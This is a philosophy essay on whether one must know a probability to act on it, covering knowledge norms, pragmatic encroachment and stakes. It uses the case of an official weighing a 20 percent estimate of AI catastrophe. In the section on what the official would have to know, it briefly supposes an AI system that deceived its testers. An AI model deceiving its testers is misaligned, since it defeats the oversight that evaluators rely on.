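# Must You Know a Probability to Act on It? Knowledge Norms, High Stakes and Estimates of AI Catastrophe

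## The question and the ideas it depends on

The knowledge norm of action is the rule that a person may treat a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Philosophers have debated it seriously since the early 2000s, mostly using examples about plain facts, such as whether the bank opens on Saturday or whether the restaurant is to the left. Probabilities are harder to fit under the rule. Suppose an adviser tells a government official that a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence is 20 percent likely, and she must decide whether to pay for a protective measure. She clearly does not know that a catastrophe will happen. It is much less clear whether she knows that one is 20 percent likely, since published estimates differ widely and perhaps nobody knows the right one. If she may act only on what she knows, she may seem to have nothing to act on, even though doing nothing is also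 a choice that needs a reason.

Hawthorne and Stanley stated the norm in this form in *Knowledge and Action* (2008). One of their examples is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. You hold a ticket that cost a dollar. Someone offers you a cent for it and you sell, reasoning that the ticket will lose and a cent is better than nothing. This reasoning is absurd, although its premise that the ticket will lose is 99.99 percent likely to be true. Hawthorne and Stanley explain the absurdity by saying that you do not know the ticket will lose. A rival explanation, which does not involve knowledge, is that a cent is a bad price because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average.

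### The right act on a bad premise

What the official should do, what she may cite as her reason, and whether anyone may blame her if she goes wrong are separate questions. Hawthorne and Stanley distinguish the first two with the case of a doctor who performs a dangerous operation. The risk is worth taking, so he is right to operate. But his reason for operating is that the patient will not die, which is a bad reason because he does not know it. Likewise, if the official pays for the measure because "a catastrophe is coming", when she does not know that, she may well be doing the right thing for a bad reason.

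There can also be a reason for the measure that the official is not in a position to cite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives the example of Iris, who sits at a bar with a glass of petrol in front of her. There is a reason for her not to drink, but on the view that goes with the norm, she has that reason only once she knows about the petrol. Likewise, a dangerous flaw in a company's AI system might be a reason for the measure without being a reason the official has.

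A person can break the norm and have an excuse. Someone who rushes out with an umbrella, with no time to find out how likely rain is, acts on a claim she does not know. Hawthorne and Stanley hold that she breaks the norm for an understandable reason. They think a doctor has no excuse if he uses a needle while aware that he does not know it is safe, even if it turns out to be clean. An official who had every reason to trust a forecast that later proves to contain an error has an excuse. An official who presents the 20 percent to parliament as an established figure, knowing it is somebody's guess, is more like the doctor.

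### Credence, belief and probability

A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is rational when her evidence supports it. *Outright belief* is taking a claim to be true, rather than having some degree of confidence in it, and people act differently on the two. In Hawthorne and Stanley's example, a walker who thinks rain very likely takes an umbrella, but he would cancel the walk if he believed that it *will* rain.

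The words "a catastrophe is 20 percent likely" can express either state of mind. The official may have a credence of 0.2 that a catastrophe will happen, without ever having thought about probabilities. Or she may believe outright a claim about a probability. Traditional accounts of knowledge deal only with outright belief, so on those accounts only the claim about a probability can be known. Sarah Moss (2018) argues that a credence, such as a 0.4 credence that it is raining, can be knowledge in just the way that a full belief can. The content of this *probabilistic knowledge* is a probability judgment, not a plain fact.

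Hawthorne and Stanley use the notion of *epistemic probability*, which is how likely a claim is given everything a person knows. Suppose a driver has asked five people the way to a restaurant and knows that three of them pointed left. If she knows nothing else relevant, the epistemic probability for her that the restaurant is on the left might be 0.6. Her credence could differ, because people are sometimes more anxious or more hopeful than they have grounds to be. An official who has just watched a film about runaway machines might have a credence of 0.5 in catastrophe while everything she knows supports 0.2. Any claim a person knows has an epistemic probability of 1 for that person, because it is part of the knowledge that fixes the probability.

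### The official's decision

An act's *expected utility* is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On the standard theory of rational choice, a person should take the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the official's measure lowers utility by 1 unit whatever happens, and that a catastrophe lowers it by 50 units. The probability of catastrophe is *p* without the measure, and the measure halves it.

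| | Certain cost | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected loss if *p* is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | *p* | 50*p* | 10 |
| Take the measure | 1 | *p*/2 | 1 + 25*p* | 6 |

The gain from acting is the difference between the two expected losses, 50*p* − (1 + 25*p*), or 25*p* − 1. At 20 percent, the official gains 4 units by taking the measure. The gain is zero when *p* is 4 percent. This is the *break-even probability*, the probability of catastrophe above which a protective measure is worth its cost. More generally, if a measure costs *c* and removes a fraction *r* of the probability of a loss *L*, the break-even probability is *c*/(*rL*), in her case 1/(0.5 × 50).

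So for this decision the official only needs the probability to be above 4 percent; she does not need the figure of 20 percent. By acting, she would still gain 1.5 units at 10 percent and 0.25 units at 5 percent, but she would lose 0.75 units at 1 percent. The arithmetic does not settle whether *p* should be her actual credence, the credence that her evidence supports, or the epistemic probability. It also does not settle whether she has to know the value she uses for *p*.

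### Two lunches

This calculation represents the size of the catastrophe as a loss of 50 units. Some philosophers think that size may also affect whether the official knows anything about the probability at all. *Pragmatic encroachment* is the thesis that what is at stake for a person can affect whether she knows something, even if her evidence stays the same.

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, illustrate it with two lunches. Hannah has put three sandwiches in the refrigerator and told Sarah which is which: peanut butter on the left, tuna in the middle, almond butter on the right. In the first case, a friend without allergies asks for almond butter. Sarah points to the sandwich on the right and tells her that it is almond butter, and it seems natural to say that Sarah knows this. In the second case, the guest is a nephew with a severe peanut allergy,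 who would slightly prefer almond butter to tuna. Sarah can recognise the tuna by sight but cannot tell the other two apart, so she gives him the tuna. Here Ross and Schroeder are inclined to say that she does not know that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, even though she has the same evidence in both cases, Hannah's word.

Those who accept pragmatic encroachment think these verdicts are correct. Evidentialists, who think that only evidence bears on what one should believe, would reply that Sarah knows just as much at the second lunch and that only how she should act has changed. Lloyd (2026) explains this reply with a similar case in *Pragmatic Encroachment*.

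Encroachment does not follow from the knowledge norm alone. Under the norm, a person who does not know a claim may not use it as a reason. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, arguments for encroachment usually rely on the converse principle, that a person who knows a claim may act on it. Sarah may not act on the claim about the sandwich when the nephew is there, so by that principle she does not know it. Someone who accepts both the norm and encroachment has a particular worry about the official, because an enormous potential loss might deprive her of the knowledge that would let her act to prevent it.

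### What "high stakes" can mean

Whether that worry has force depends partly on what "high stakes" means. Worsnip (2015), in *Two Kinds of Stakes*, distinguishes what is at stake in whether a claim is true from what is at stake in whether someone relies on it. For the official, it helps to add a third kind, the price of the precaution. People who call her stakes high might mean that the catastrophe would be terrible, that it would be terrible to rely wrongly on some claim about it, or that the measure is very expensive, and one of these can be true without the others.

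An event can cause huge losses even when nobody has a decision to make about it. Baumann, in *What's a(t) stake?*, imagines that a tornado may hit his house and that nothing anyone does will make a difference. He calculates such "event-stakes" by multiplying the difference in value between the two outcomes by the probability of the event. If the official had no measure available, she would have nothing to decide, but her event-stakes on this formula would still be 50 × 0.2, or 10 units.

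Reliance is different because it involves a choice. If Sarah relies on the claim that the right-hand sandwich is almond butter, a mistake could kill her nephew, while being right would only give him a lunch he slightly prefers. Russell (2017), in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, divides the loss from being wrong by the gain from being right. If this ratio is *S*, then in a simple choice between two acts it is rational to act on the claim only if one's credence in it is at least *S*/(1 + *S*).

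The same reasoning applies to the claim that AI will cause no catastrophe even if the government does nothing. An official who relies on this claim skips the measure. If she is right, she saves 1 unit. If she is wrong, she loses 50 units. Her expected loss with the measure would have been 26, so she is 24 units worse off for skipping it. The ratio of loss to gain is 24 to 1, so she would need a credence of at least 24/25, or 96 percent, in the claim before she could rationally rely on it. This threshold is equivalent to the 4 percent break-even probability of catastrophe.

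This threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit. In Russell's example, one person must pick which of two boxes contains £1, and another must pick which of two contains £1,000. The ratio is 1 to 1 for both, so a credence of one half is enough for each. Russell concedes that this is a little counter-intuitive as an account of how much is at stake, since the second person has more money to lose. Likewise, if the catastrophe and the measure both cost a thousand times as much, the official's break-even probability would still be 4 percent.

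Baumann thinks that the ratio measures the wrong thing. He describes a fork in the road where one way leads to heaven and the other to hell, with even odds as to which is which. Russell's ratio for "heaven is to the left" is again 1, which Baumann considers far too low. He would instead take the difference between how well one fares by relying on the claim if it is true and if it is false, and multiply it by the probability that it is false. In his view, Russell has captured how much it matters which act one chooses, which is very little at a fork where the traveller has no more reason to go left than right. Russell and Baumann may be interested in different quantities more than they are in conflict, but anyone who claims that high stakes destroy knowledge has to say which quantity destroys it.

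Lastly, the precaution may be expensive. If the official's measure cost 20 units instead of 1 and nothing else changed, the break-even probability would be 80 percent, and at 20 percent she would lose 15 units by acting. Baumann notes a similar structure in climate policy, where acting on the claim that serious climate change is under way means drastic measures that would look like a great loss if the claim were false. "The stakes are too high to rely on a shaky estimate" can therefore be an argument for the measure or against it, depending on whether the speaker is thinking of the 50 units at stake in the catastrophe or the 20 that the measure costs.

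### Three positions

Philosophers disagree about what the official needs before she may act on the 20 percent. Hawthorne and Stanley hold that she may act only on facts she knows, which can include the fact that a catastrophe is 20 percent likely given everything she knows. Moss (2013) argues in *Epistemology Formalized* that a credence can itself be knowledge. Under a norm of action built on that idea, the official may act on her credence of 0.2 only if it is knowledge. Others, including Wolfgang Schwarz in a reply to Hawthorne and Stanley, hold that she may act on a rational credence even if it isn't knowledge.

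## First position: act only on facts you know, including facts about likelihood

### How people criticise decisions

Hawthorne and Stanley begin with how people criticise one another's decisions. Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant where they have a time-limited reservation. Instead of asking for directions, Hannah follows a hunch that it is down a street on the left. When she turns out to be wrong, Sarah can naturally complain that Hannah should not have gone down this street, because she did not know that the restaurant was there. John gives up his health insurance because he thinks he is healthy enough. His mother can object that he does not know that he will stay healthy. The same objection applies to someone who sells a lottery ticket for a cent because he thinks it will lose.

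Orders give rise to similar complaints. Suppose a prison guard has orders to shoot a prisoner if and only if the prisoner is trying to escape. If the guard shoots on a baseless hunch, he is at fault, even if the prisoner was trying to escape. A sous-chef told to take a cake out of the oven when it is done looks incompetent if he takes it out without knowing whether it is done, even if it is.

Perhaps these people lack only a justified belief. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that people outside philosophy classrooms say "you didn't know" and hardly ever say "your belief was not justified". They also describe a case in which they think a justified belief is not even an excuse. Another Hannah's husband, Mordechai, goes missing in a war. She waits five years, reasonably assumes he is dead, and remarries. He then returns from captivity and complains that she should not have remarried without knowing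 that he had died. They find his complaint reasonable, but a reader who thinks five years is long enough to wait will not be persuaded by it.

The restaurant and insurance cases have a different weakness. Both decisions were poor gambles, since a hunch does not make it likely that the restaurant is on the left, and even a healthy man may fall ill. A defender of expected utility can therefore criticise Hannah and John without mentioning knowledge, just as she can say that a cent is a bad price for the ticket. To show that knowledge matters in its own right, we need a case like the doctor's operation, in which the person does the right thing but there is still something to criticise. Suppose you sell a ticket with an expected return of two dollars for five dollars, on the grounds that it will lose. The price is good, but "it will lose" is a bad reason to sell, even if the ticket does lose.

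### The two principles

Hawthorne and Stanley call the knowledge norm of action the *Action-Knowledge Principle*. Under it, you may treat a claim as a reason for acting only if you know it. Knowledge is not quite sufficient, because most of what you know is irrelevant to any given choice. To capture relevance, they call a choice *p-dependent* if and only if the best option assuming *p* is true differs from the best option assuming *p* is false. Their *Reason-Knowledge Principle* covers *p*-dependent choices. In such a choice, you may use *p* as a reason if you know it, and not otherwise. The principle only gives permission, so you don't have to use everything relevant that you know each time you act.

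The official's choice depends on whether there will be a catastrophe if she does nothing. The measure is the better option if there will be one, and otherwise doing nothing is. If she knew that there would be one, she could use that as a reason. Her choice does not depend on who chaired the committee that proposed the measure, even if she knows who it was.

Neither principle determines which option she should take. For that, Hawthorne and Stanley accept expected utility, provided that the probabilities are epistemic ones and not the person's credences. In their example, someone knows that she has turned off the coffee pot but becomes a little anxious about it after leaving the house, and her credence that it is off drops below 1. If her credence determined what she should do, and a fire would be bad enough, she should go back and check. But the epistemic probability that the pot is off is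 still 1, because she knows that it is off. On their view she should keep walking, although they would not call it inexcusable to go back.

### Why known claims have probability 1

A lottery example offers one argument for assigning a probability of 1 to whatever we know, even though that seems too much for something as ordinary as knowing that a coffee pot is off. Selling a ticket for a cent maximises expected utility only if the chance of winning $5,000 is worth less than a cent, which requires a probability of losing above 99.9998 percent. The ticket's actual probability of losing is 99.99 percent. Hawthorne and Stanley point out that the only ready way to raise it that far would be to know that the ticket will lose. So when someone objects that the seller did not know this, she explains why the sale is irrational, because knowing it would have raised the probability enough to change whether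 he should sell.

Another argument concerns *multi-premise closure*, the principle that you can come to know something by deducing it from several things you know. Hawthorne and Stanley think this principle faces a problem if you can know something whose probability is below 1. The framework of Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath allows such knowledge, and also holds that if you know something, it should not be a problem to act as if it is true. Suppose an act brings a £10 fine if one law is in force and another £10 fine if a second law is in force. You are 90 percent confident of each law and 80 percent confident that both are in force. Hawthorne and Stanley give no value for the act itself, so suppose it is worth £19.50 to you.

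| What you take for granted | Expected fines | Gain from the act |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £18.00 | £1.50 |
| One of the laws is in force | £18.89 | £0.61 |
| Both laws are in force | £20.00 | −£0.50 |

Taking either law for granted would not change your decision, but taking both for granted would. If a claim with a probability of 0.9 can count as known whenever taking it for granted would not change your decision, you might know that each law is in force without knowing that both are, even after putting the two together. This cannot happen if everything you know has probability 1, because the conjunction of two such claims also has probability 1. Hawthorne and Stanley admit that many epistemologists would rather give up multi-premise closure, the principle that you know what you competently deduce from several things you know, so the argument will only persuade people who want to keep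 that principle.

A problem with this view is that it seems to recommend absurd bets. If you know that the coffee pot is off, expected utility favours a bet that costs you three dollars if it is on and pays a million-millionth of a penny if it is off. Almost nobody would think such a bet wise, which on this view suggests that we know next to nothing. One of Hawthorne and Stanley's replies is that knowledge may disappear when a lot is at stake. Gao (2016), in *Belief, Knowledge and Action*, reads them as keeping this idea separate from the norm itself, and it does not help here anyway, since three dollars is not a lot. Their other reply is that a person who takes the bet acts as he should if he does know, but shows a worrying trait of character, because he would take it just as readily if he only seemed to know. This may explain why we would not want to be like him, but it still commits them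 to saying that he was right to take the bet.

The same point applies when the known claim is itself about a probability. If the official knows that a catastrophe is 20 percent likely, then the claim "a catastrophe is 20 percent likely" has probability 1 for her, and she may ignore the possibility that her evidence really supports 2 percent.

### Schiffer's umbrella

Stephen Schiffer objects in *Interest-Relative Invariantism* (2007) that people often act properly on things they do not know. You can be completely justified in carrying an umbrella when you do not know that it will rain and believe it only to degree 0.4. The usual Bayesian explanation is that carrying it has the greatest expected utility, and this explanation does not appeal to knowledge. Schulz (2022) states the objection this way in *Partial Reliance*: the knowledge norm is false because it is sometimes appropriate to rely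 on uncertain propositions in practical reasoning, and at least some of these propositions are not known.

A quick answer is that you do not treat "it will rain" as a reason at all. Schulz attributes this answer to Alexander Jackson, who holds that treating something as a reason requires fully believing it. Your credence in rain is only 0.4, so you have not broken the norm. This deals with the counterexample, but you presumably had some reason for taking the umbrella, and we still don't know what it was.

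Hawthorne and Stanley try to identify the reason for acting in the umbrella case and in a case of their own, in which a driver comes to a fork in the road and thinks it somewhat more likely that the restaurant is to the left. She cannot call anyone or check a map. If the epistemic probability that it is on the left is 0.7, expected utility may well favour turning left, and they accept that. But on their view she may not turn left because the restaurant *is* on the left, since she does not know this. Her reason can instead be that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, which she can believe outright and can know. This likelihood is an epistemic probability, not an objective chance.

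There is a chance of rain on most days, so that fact alone is a poor reason to carry an umbrella. Hawthorne and Stanley say the walker's reason is that rain is reasonably likely, meaning likely enough to be worth the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Sarah Moss answers Schiffer differently, holding that the credence of 0.4 can itself be knowledge.

If likelihoods can be reasons, it is less clear why Hannah deserved criticism for not knowing where the restaurant was. Perhaps her reason was that it was fairly likely to be on the left, and she knew that. Susanna Siegel put this worry to Hawthorne and Stanley. They reply that a fair chance of being right may not be enough when one could simply stop and ask, and that people who don't know where a restaurant is seldom have evidence that makes them nearly certain, so we assume that Hannah's probability was too low to justify walking on. This is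 plausible, but it means that "you did not know" is a fair criticism of her partly because not knowing is a good sign that the odds were poor, which is much the same as what the defender of expected utility said. The case in which you rightly sell your ticket for five dollars is better evidence for the norm, because the odds justify the sale and the only fault is in your reason for selling.

### Difficulties for the reply

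David Chalmers raised a worry about the driver's reason for turning left. If she knows the way, her reason is a fact about the restaurant, but if she doesn't, it seems to be a fact about herself, namely that her own knowledge makes it likely that the restaurant is on the left. It would be strange if people thought about the road when they were sure of the way and about their own minds when they were not. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that she could instead turn left because three of the five people she asked pointed left, which is a fact about what those people did. They claim that whenever someone properly acts on a known likelihood, she also knows facts that give rise to that likelihood but are not themselves about likelihoods, and she could have used those facts as her reason.

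Schulz distinguishes this answer from the one about known likelihoods, because you can know the facts behind a probability without knowing the probability itself. Suppose that left and right were equally likely before she asked, and that each passer-by answers independently and is right with probability *r*. After three have pointed left and two right, two answers on each side cancel out, so the probability that the restaurant is on the left is *r*. If passers-by are right 60 percent of the time, it is 0.6, and if they are right 90 percent of the time, it is 0.9. At the fork this makes no difference, because she should turn left either way. But if she could spend a little time checking a map, she might need to know which it was, and she could not work that out just from knowing that three out of five pointed left.

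Someone can also fail to know her own epistemic probability. Philosophers call a condition *luminous* if a person is always in a position to know that it holds when it does, and Hawthorne and Stanley doubt that epistemic probabilities are luminous. In their example, the probability of some claim on your evidence is 0.5, and you ought to prefer one contract to another because of this. If you do not know that the probability is 0.5, the fact that it is 0.5 is still a reason to choose the better contract, but it cannot be *your* reason.

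People may often not know the exact probability of a claim on their evidence. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues that rational uncertainty about what opinions one should have is pervasive, and a person who is unsure how confident her evidence should make her about rain will often not know the exact probability of rain on that evidence. Cresto (2010), in *On Reasons and Epistemic Rationality*, reads the Reason-Knowledge Principle as requiring, in cases like these, that the person know that the probability of *p* given her total knowledge equals some number *r*. Cresto considers it problematic to demand that people never give a probability claim as a reason unless they know it to be true.

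Hawthorne and Stanley do not require knowledge of an exact probability, however. In their discussion of the fork, it is enough to know that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, or sufficiently likely to be there. A person can know this without knowing whether the probability is 0.65 or 0.75. The difficulty returns only when the probability is close to the point at which the decision changes, which for the official is 4 percent. If her evidence supports 5 percent but she cannot tell this from 3 percent, she ought to take the measure even though she does not know that the probability is high enough to justify it.

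Hawthorne and Stanley reply that every theory of rational action has this kind of problem. Suppose you gradually stop feeling cold. On the view that your actual credences should guide you, you should bet at any odds that you feel cold at the last moment when you are certain of it. A moment later you should not, although you cannot tell the two moments apart. They are right that rival theories face this problem too, though perhaps to a lesser extent, since it is usually easier to tell roughly how confident you are than to work out what everything you know supports.

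Schiffer also objects that someone without the concept of probability, Jane in his example, can still be right to act on a partial belief. Hawthorne and Stanley take this point to be about animals and children, and perhaps some adults. Their main answer is again that the underlying facts can serve as reasons. A dog that follows the stronger scent to the left does not need to think that the rabbit is probably on the left. They also warn against making the concept too intellectual. Anyone who understands "there's a decent chance of rain, so we should bring an umbrella" has it, even without having studied confirmation theory. This seems right, but it does not explain how a creature without the concept decides how much weight to give the scent. The natural explanation is that it has some degree of confidence about where the rabbit is, which is the kind of partial belief Schiffer meant.

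### What the official would have to know

On this position, the official may treat "a catastrophe is 20 percent likely" as a reason only if she knows that her own knowledge supports that figure. Her adviser's word is not automatically enough, because epistemic probability is relative to a person, and he may have read technical reports that she has not. A catastrophe could be 20 percent likely given what he knows and 10 percent likely given what she knew before they spoke. Once he tells her his figure, she knows that he gave it, and if she also knows that he is reliable on such matters, the probability for her may move to about 20 percent. If she knows that an equally qualified adviser has said 2 percent, the probability for her may be different.

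Her choice depends, in Hawthorne and Stanley's sense, on whether the probability is above her break-even point of 4 percent, but it need not depend on whether it is exactly 20 percent. She could know that the probability is above 4 percent, just as someone could know that rain is "likely enough to be worth carrying an umbrella", while being quite unsure of the exact figure. If she knows this, she can give it as her reason and fully comply with the norm.

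If she does not know even that, she can still cite the facts she knows behind the estimate, for example that an AI system of the relevant kind deceived its testers. But a fact can make a catastrophe more likely without making it likely enough to justify the measure. If the deception raised the probability from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, it would be a good reason to worry, but the measure would still not be worth taking.

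Hawthorne and Stanley can accept this, because they think a fact can be a proper reason for acting without being enough to settle what to do. If everything the official knows supports a probability above 4 percent, the measure is the rational choice whether or not she knows that it does, and her reason for taking it can be that the system deceived its testers. So the norm places few limits on which option she may choose, and more on what she may say in defence of her choice. She may not tell parliament that the risk is 20 percent, or that it is above 4 percent, unless she knows it. An official who refuses to pay for the measure because the risk is too small to bother with is also making a claim about likelihood, and he must know that claim to be true.

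## Second position: a credence can guide action only if it is knowledge

Hawthorne and Stanley answer Schiffer by finding a known fact that the person with the umbrella can act on. Sarah Moss thinks this person's credence in rain can itself be the reason to act, as long as it is knowledge. She proposed this in section 6 of *Epistemology Formalized* and developed it in chapter 9 of *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). She keeps the rule that people may act only on what they know, but she thinks they know many more kinds of things than traditional accounts allow.

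### What it takes to know a probability

On the usual account, if you are 50 percent confident that Kenny is in Hamburg, you partly believe that he is there. Moss thinks you have an ordinary belief with a *probabilistic content*, that Kenny is 50 percent likely to be in Hamburg. *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew 2017) explains that she models this content as a set of probability functions, all those that give Kenny's being in Hamburg a probability of exactly 0.5. The content "Kenny is more likely than not to be in Hamburg" is the larger set of functions that give it more than 0.5. Knowing such a content takes more than having the right number for good reasons. Suppose a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Your credence in heads is 0.6 because Sarah's is, and you have good reason to think she is an expert on biased coins. But this time Sarah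 never inspected the coin and made the number up. Your credence is justified and correct, but you do not know that heads is 60 percent likely, as someone who knew the coin's bias would.

This differs from knowing a fact about likelihood in Hawthorne and Stanley's sense. Pavese (2020), in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, points out that for Moss the content of the belief that rain is likely is not a claim about objective chances, the believer's evidence or her state of mind. That answers Chalmers's worry that the driver at the fork turns left because of a fact about herself. Her credence is about where the restaurant is, just as her belief would be if she knew the way.

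It also helps with Schiffer's Jane, who acts on a partial belief although she lacks the concept of probability. Pavese gives the example of a dog, Fido, who can know how to bring back a bone without being able to assess his chances of success. He may just be highly confident of bringing it back, and that credence can be knowledge. She treats Kieran Setiya's case of Mary the same way. Mary's arm was paralysed and has now healed, but she does not fully believe that it has. She tries to clench her fist and succeeds. She does not outright believe that she can do it, but she is confident enough to make trying worthwhile, and Pavese argues that this confidence may be knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley would have to find some plain fact for Mary to act on.

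Moss's view also gives a simple account of advice. Normally, when I tell you that it will rain on Saturday and you believe me, you come to believe what I believe. According to Greco's *Justifications and Excuses in Epistemology*, Moss extends this picture of communication to probabilities. If the official's adviser tells her that a catastrophe is 20 percent likely, she can accept exactly what he said. Advice is more complicated on Hawthorne and Stanley's view, because the epistemic probability of a catastrophe may differ between them.

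The most obvious objection is that one can know only what is true, and it is unclear how a credence could be true. Easwaran, in a review of *Probabilistic Knowledge*, calls this the biggest worry about the view. The restaurant is either on the left or on the right, so in what sense is it true that it is *probably* on the left? According to Pavese, Moss answers that there is nothing more to this being true than the restaurant probably being on the left. Moss treats *safety* the same way. A belief is safe if one could not easily have held it falsely, so a belief that rain is likely is safe if one could not easily have held it when rain was not likely. Pavese worries that we may understand this condition only because we are thinking of chances or a body of evidence, which the words "rain is likely" can also describe.

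Moss's answer may show that it makes sense to call a credence true, but it gives us no way to find out which credence is true. With the coin, we can find out by looking at its bias. But if one official thinks a catastrophe is 2 percent likely and another thinks it is 20 percent likely, each will say her own view is true, and Moss's account of truth will not settle who is right.

### Moss's two norms

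Moss proposes one norm for reasons and another for choices. In Pettigrew's formulation, the *Probabilistic Knowledge Norm for Reasons* holds that your credal state, meaning your credences taken together, can give you a reason for a choice only if it is knowledge. The *Probabilistic Knowledge Norm for Decisions* is more elaborate because people often know only roughly how likely something is. It uses the idea of an *imprecise credence*, a state of confidence that we represent with a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. The strongest probabilistic content you know is a set of probability functions. Under the norm, you may choose an option if and only if the correct decision theory for imprecise credences would allow it for someone whose imprecise credence is exactly that set.

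Suppose the most you know about the weather is that rain is between 40 and 90 percent likely. Leaving your umbrella at home maximises expected utility if rain is 40 percent likely, but taking it does if rain is 90 percent likely. Pettigrew contrasts two rules for such cases. A *liberal* rule permits an act if it maximises expected utility on at least one probability function in the set, so you may take the umbrella or leave it. A *conservative* rule permits an act only if it does so on all of them, so it permits neither, which is awkward because you have to do one or the other. Moss's norm does not itself determine which rule is correct. When all the functions in the set favour the same act, both rules permit only that act.

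Someone can satisfy the norm for decisions while breaking the norm for reasons. Suppose you half remember a forecast and so have a credence of 0.7 in rain, but you know only that rain is at least 60 percent likely. If 60 percent is enough to make taking an umbrella worthwhile, you may take one. But if your reason for taking it is that rain is 70 percent likely, you have a bad reason, as does the doctor who is right to operate but does so because "the patient will not die".

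### Barry and the genie

In *Epistemology Formalized*, Moss applies her view to a case from Brian Weatherson. Barry has good evidence that Beth, a musician, is outside. He can go downstairs to see her, and a genie offers him a bet on whether she is there, at terrible odds. It seems sensible for Barry to go downstairs and foolish for him to take the bet. This is puzzling if his reason for going downstairs is that he knows Beth is outside, because someone who knows that should be happy to bet on it.

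Moss explains the difference by what Barry knows about how likely it is that Beth is outside. He knows that it is at least 0.8 likely, but not that it is at least 0.9999 likely. Suppose that Barry gains 10 units from seeing Beth and loses 2 by walking downstairs. Going down is then worthwhile if the probability that she is there is above 0.2, and at 0.8 he gains 6 units on average. Suppose also that with the bet he gains 1 unit if Beth is outside and loses 9,999 if she is not. At a probability of *p* the bet's expected value is *p* − 9,999(1 − *p*), or 10,000*p* − 9,999, which is zero when *p* is 0.9999. At 0.8, Barry would lose 1,999 units on average.

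So what Barry knows is a good enough reason to go downstairs but not to bet, and his knowledge about Beth need not change when the genie appears. On Weatherson's own account, however, knowledge goes away in "long-odds situations". In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) says that he knows what he had for breakfast but would not bet on it at odds of a billion to one. On this view, Barry may know that Beth is outside but lose that knowledge when the genie offers him the bet.

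Hawthorne and Stanley seem forced to recommend the absurd bet on the coffee pot, but the bet looks less troublesome for Moss. You may know that the pot is very likely to be off without knowing that this is likely enough to justify the bet. But this helps only if you do not also know that the pot is off. If you did, your knowledge would presumably rule out every probability function that gives it a probability below 1, and the bet would again seem justified.

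Lacking a good reason to take the bet is also different from having to refuse it. If all Barry knows is that it is *at least* 0.8 likely that Beth is outside, the set includes functions that make it 0.99999 likely, and on those the bet is good. A liberal rule would therefore allow him to take it. For the rule to require him to refuse, Barry must also know an upper limit, such as that it is at most 0.99 likely that she is there. He probably does know something like this, since he knows that people sometimes mistake one person for another. But his knowledge that it is at least 0.8 likely explains only why he may go downstairs.

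### Statistics and reference classes

Many of our credences rest on statistics, and Moss thinks that such credences often fail to be knowledge. Suppose you meet Pettigrew and form a credence of 0.007 that he will die within a year, because about 0.7 percent of living people will. You also know that he is 35 and male, and the death rates for 35-year-olds and for men might each be quite different from the overall rate. For all you can tell, the right figure for him might be much lower or higher.

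A *reference class* is the group of cases whose frequencies one uses to set a probability, in this case all living people. Moss compares other reference classes to the fake barns in an example by Alvin Goldman. A traveller stops in front of a real barn and believes that it is a barn, but the area is full of barn façades that look the same from the road. Many philosophers think he does not know that it is a barn, because he cannot rule out that it is a façade. That possibility is a *relevant alternative*, one that a person must be able to rule out to know a claim. In the same way, "his death is 0.1 percent likely" may be a relevant alternative to "his death is 0.7 percent likely". If you cannot rule it out, you do not know that his death is 0.7 percent likely, even if it is.

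This argument is stronger against precise credences than against rough ones. If no relevant reference class has a death rate above 2 percent, then "Pettigrew's death is at most 2 percent likely" is compatible with all of them, and the argument doesn't prevent you from knowing it. That rough figure is enough for a friend deciding whether to invite him to a party next year, though an insurer setting a price might need the exact one.

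Moss thinks that high stakes make more reference classes relevant, so a statistical credence might be knowledge when you are choosing what to put on your toast but not when you are making a major decision about your life.

### Becoming a parent

Moss's main example of a major decision comes from L. A. Paul, who argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach you things you could not have learned any other way. For some people, becoming a parent is one of these experiences. They cannot know beforehand what it will be like, so they cannot know how much they will value it. Paul concludes that they cannot rationally use expected utility to decide whether to have a child.

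Pettigrew and others reply that someone who does not know a utility can treat it as another uncertainty. Pettigrew imagines wondering whether to apply to adopt a child. He supposes that the application is sure to succeed and that people value being a parent at −12, 3 or 10 units. If he learns what proportion of existing parents falls into each group, he can use these proportions as his credences about himself. The table gives his figures for all parents and adds invented figures for a narrower class, parents with plenty of family support.

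| | Value −12 | Value 3 | Value 10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parents | 30% | 60% | 10% | −0.8 |
| Parents with family support (invented) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.4 |

If not applying is worth 0, the figures for all parents favour not applying and those for the narrower class favour applying.

Paul replies to Pettigrew that someone who decided in this way would not be choosing authentically, because she would be deferring to facts about other people instead of consulting her own point of view. Moss objects instead that a person who uses the figures for all parents cannot rule out that the figures are different for adoptive parents, or for parents in circumstances like hers. Her precise credences are therefore not knowledge. Under the norm for reasons, she may not decide for or against adopting on the grounds that those credences favour that choice. Under the norm for decisions,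 she need not maximise expected utility relative to them. What she may do depends on the rougher probabilities she knows, which in this example may well permit both choices.

### The doctor with a 98 percent cure rate

Pettigrew's first objection is that Moss has not really defended Paul. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for a serious illness. In trials, the treatment cured 98 percent of patients and made the other 2 percent much worse, and the doctor sets her credences to match. Because the stakes are high, other reference classes are relevant, and she cannot rule out that the cure rate is very different among patients more like hers. On Moss's view, her credence of 0.98 is therefore not knowledge, so it cannot be her reason for giving the treatment.

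Paul thought that transformative experiences raise a special problem for people making choices about their own lives. The doctor is choosing for someone else, and neither she nor her patient need be facing a transformative experience. Pettigrew concludes that Moss has described a general problem with statistical evidence. He allows that Paul and Moss agree about some things. Both think it is fine to choose between Marmite and Vegemite based on what other people like, even if you have tasted neither. Both also want to keep decision theory but change its inputs. Paul would replace the ordinary utilities with the value of finding out what an experience is like, whereas Moss would replace the credences with what the person knows.

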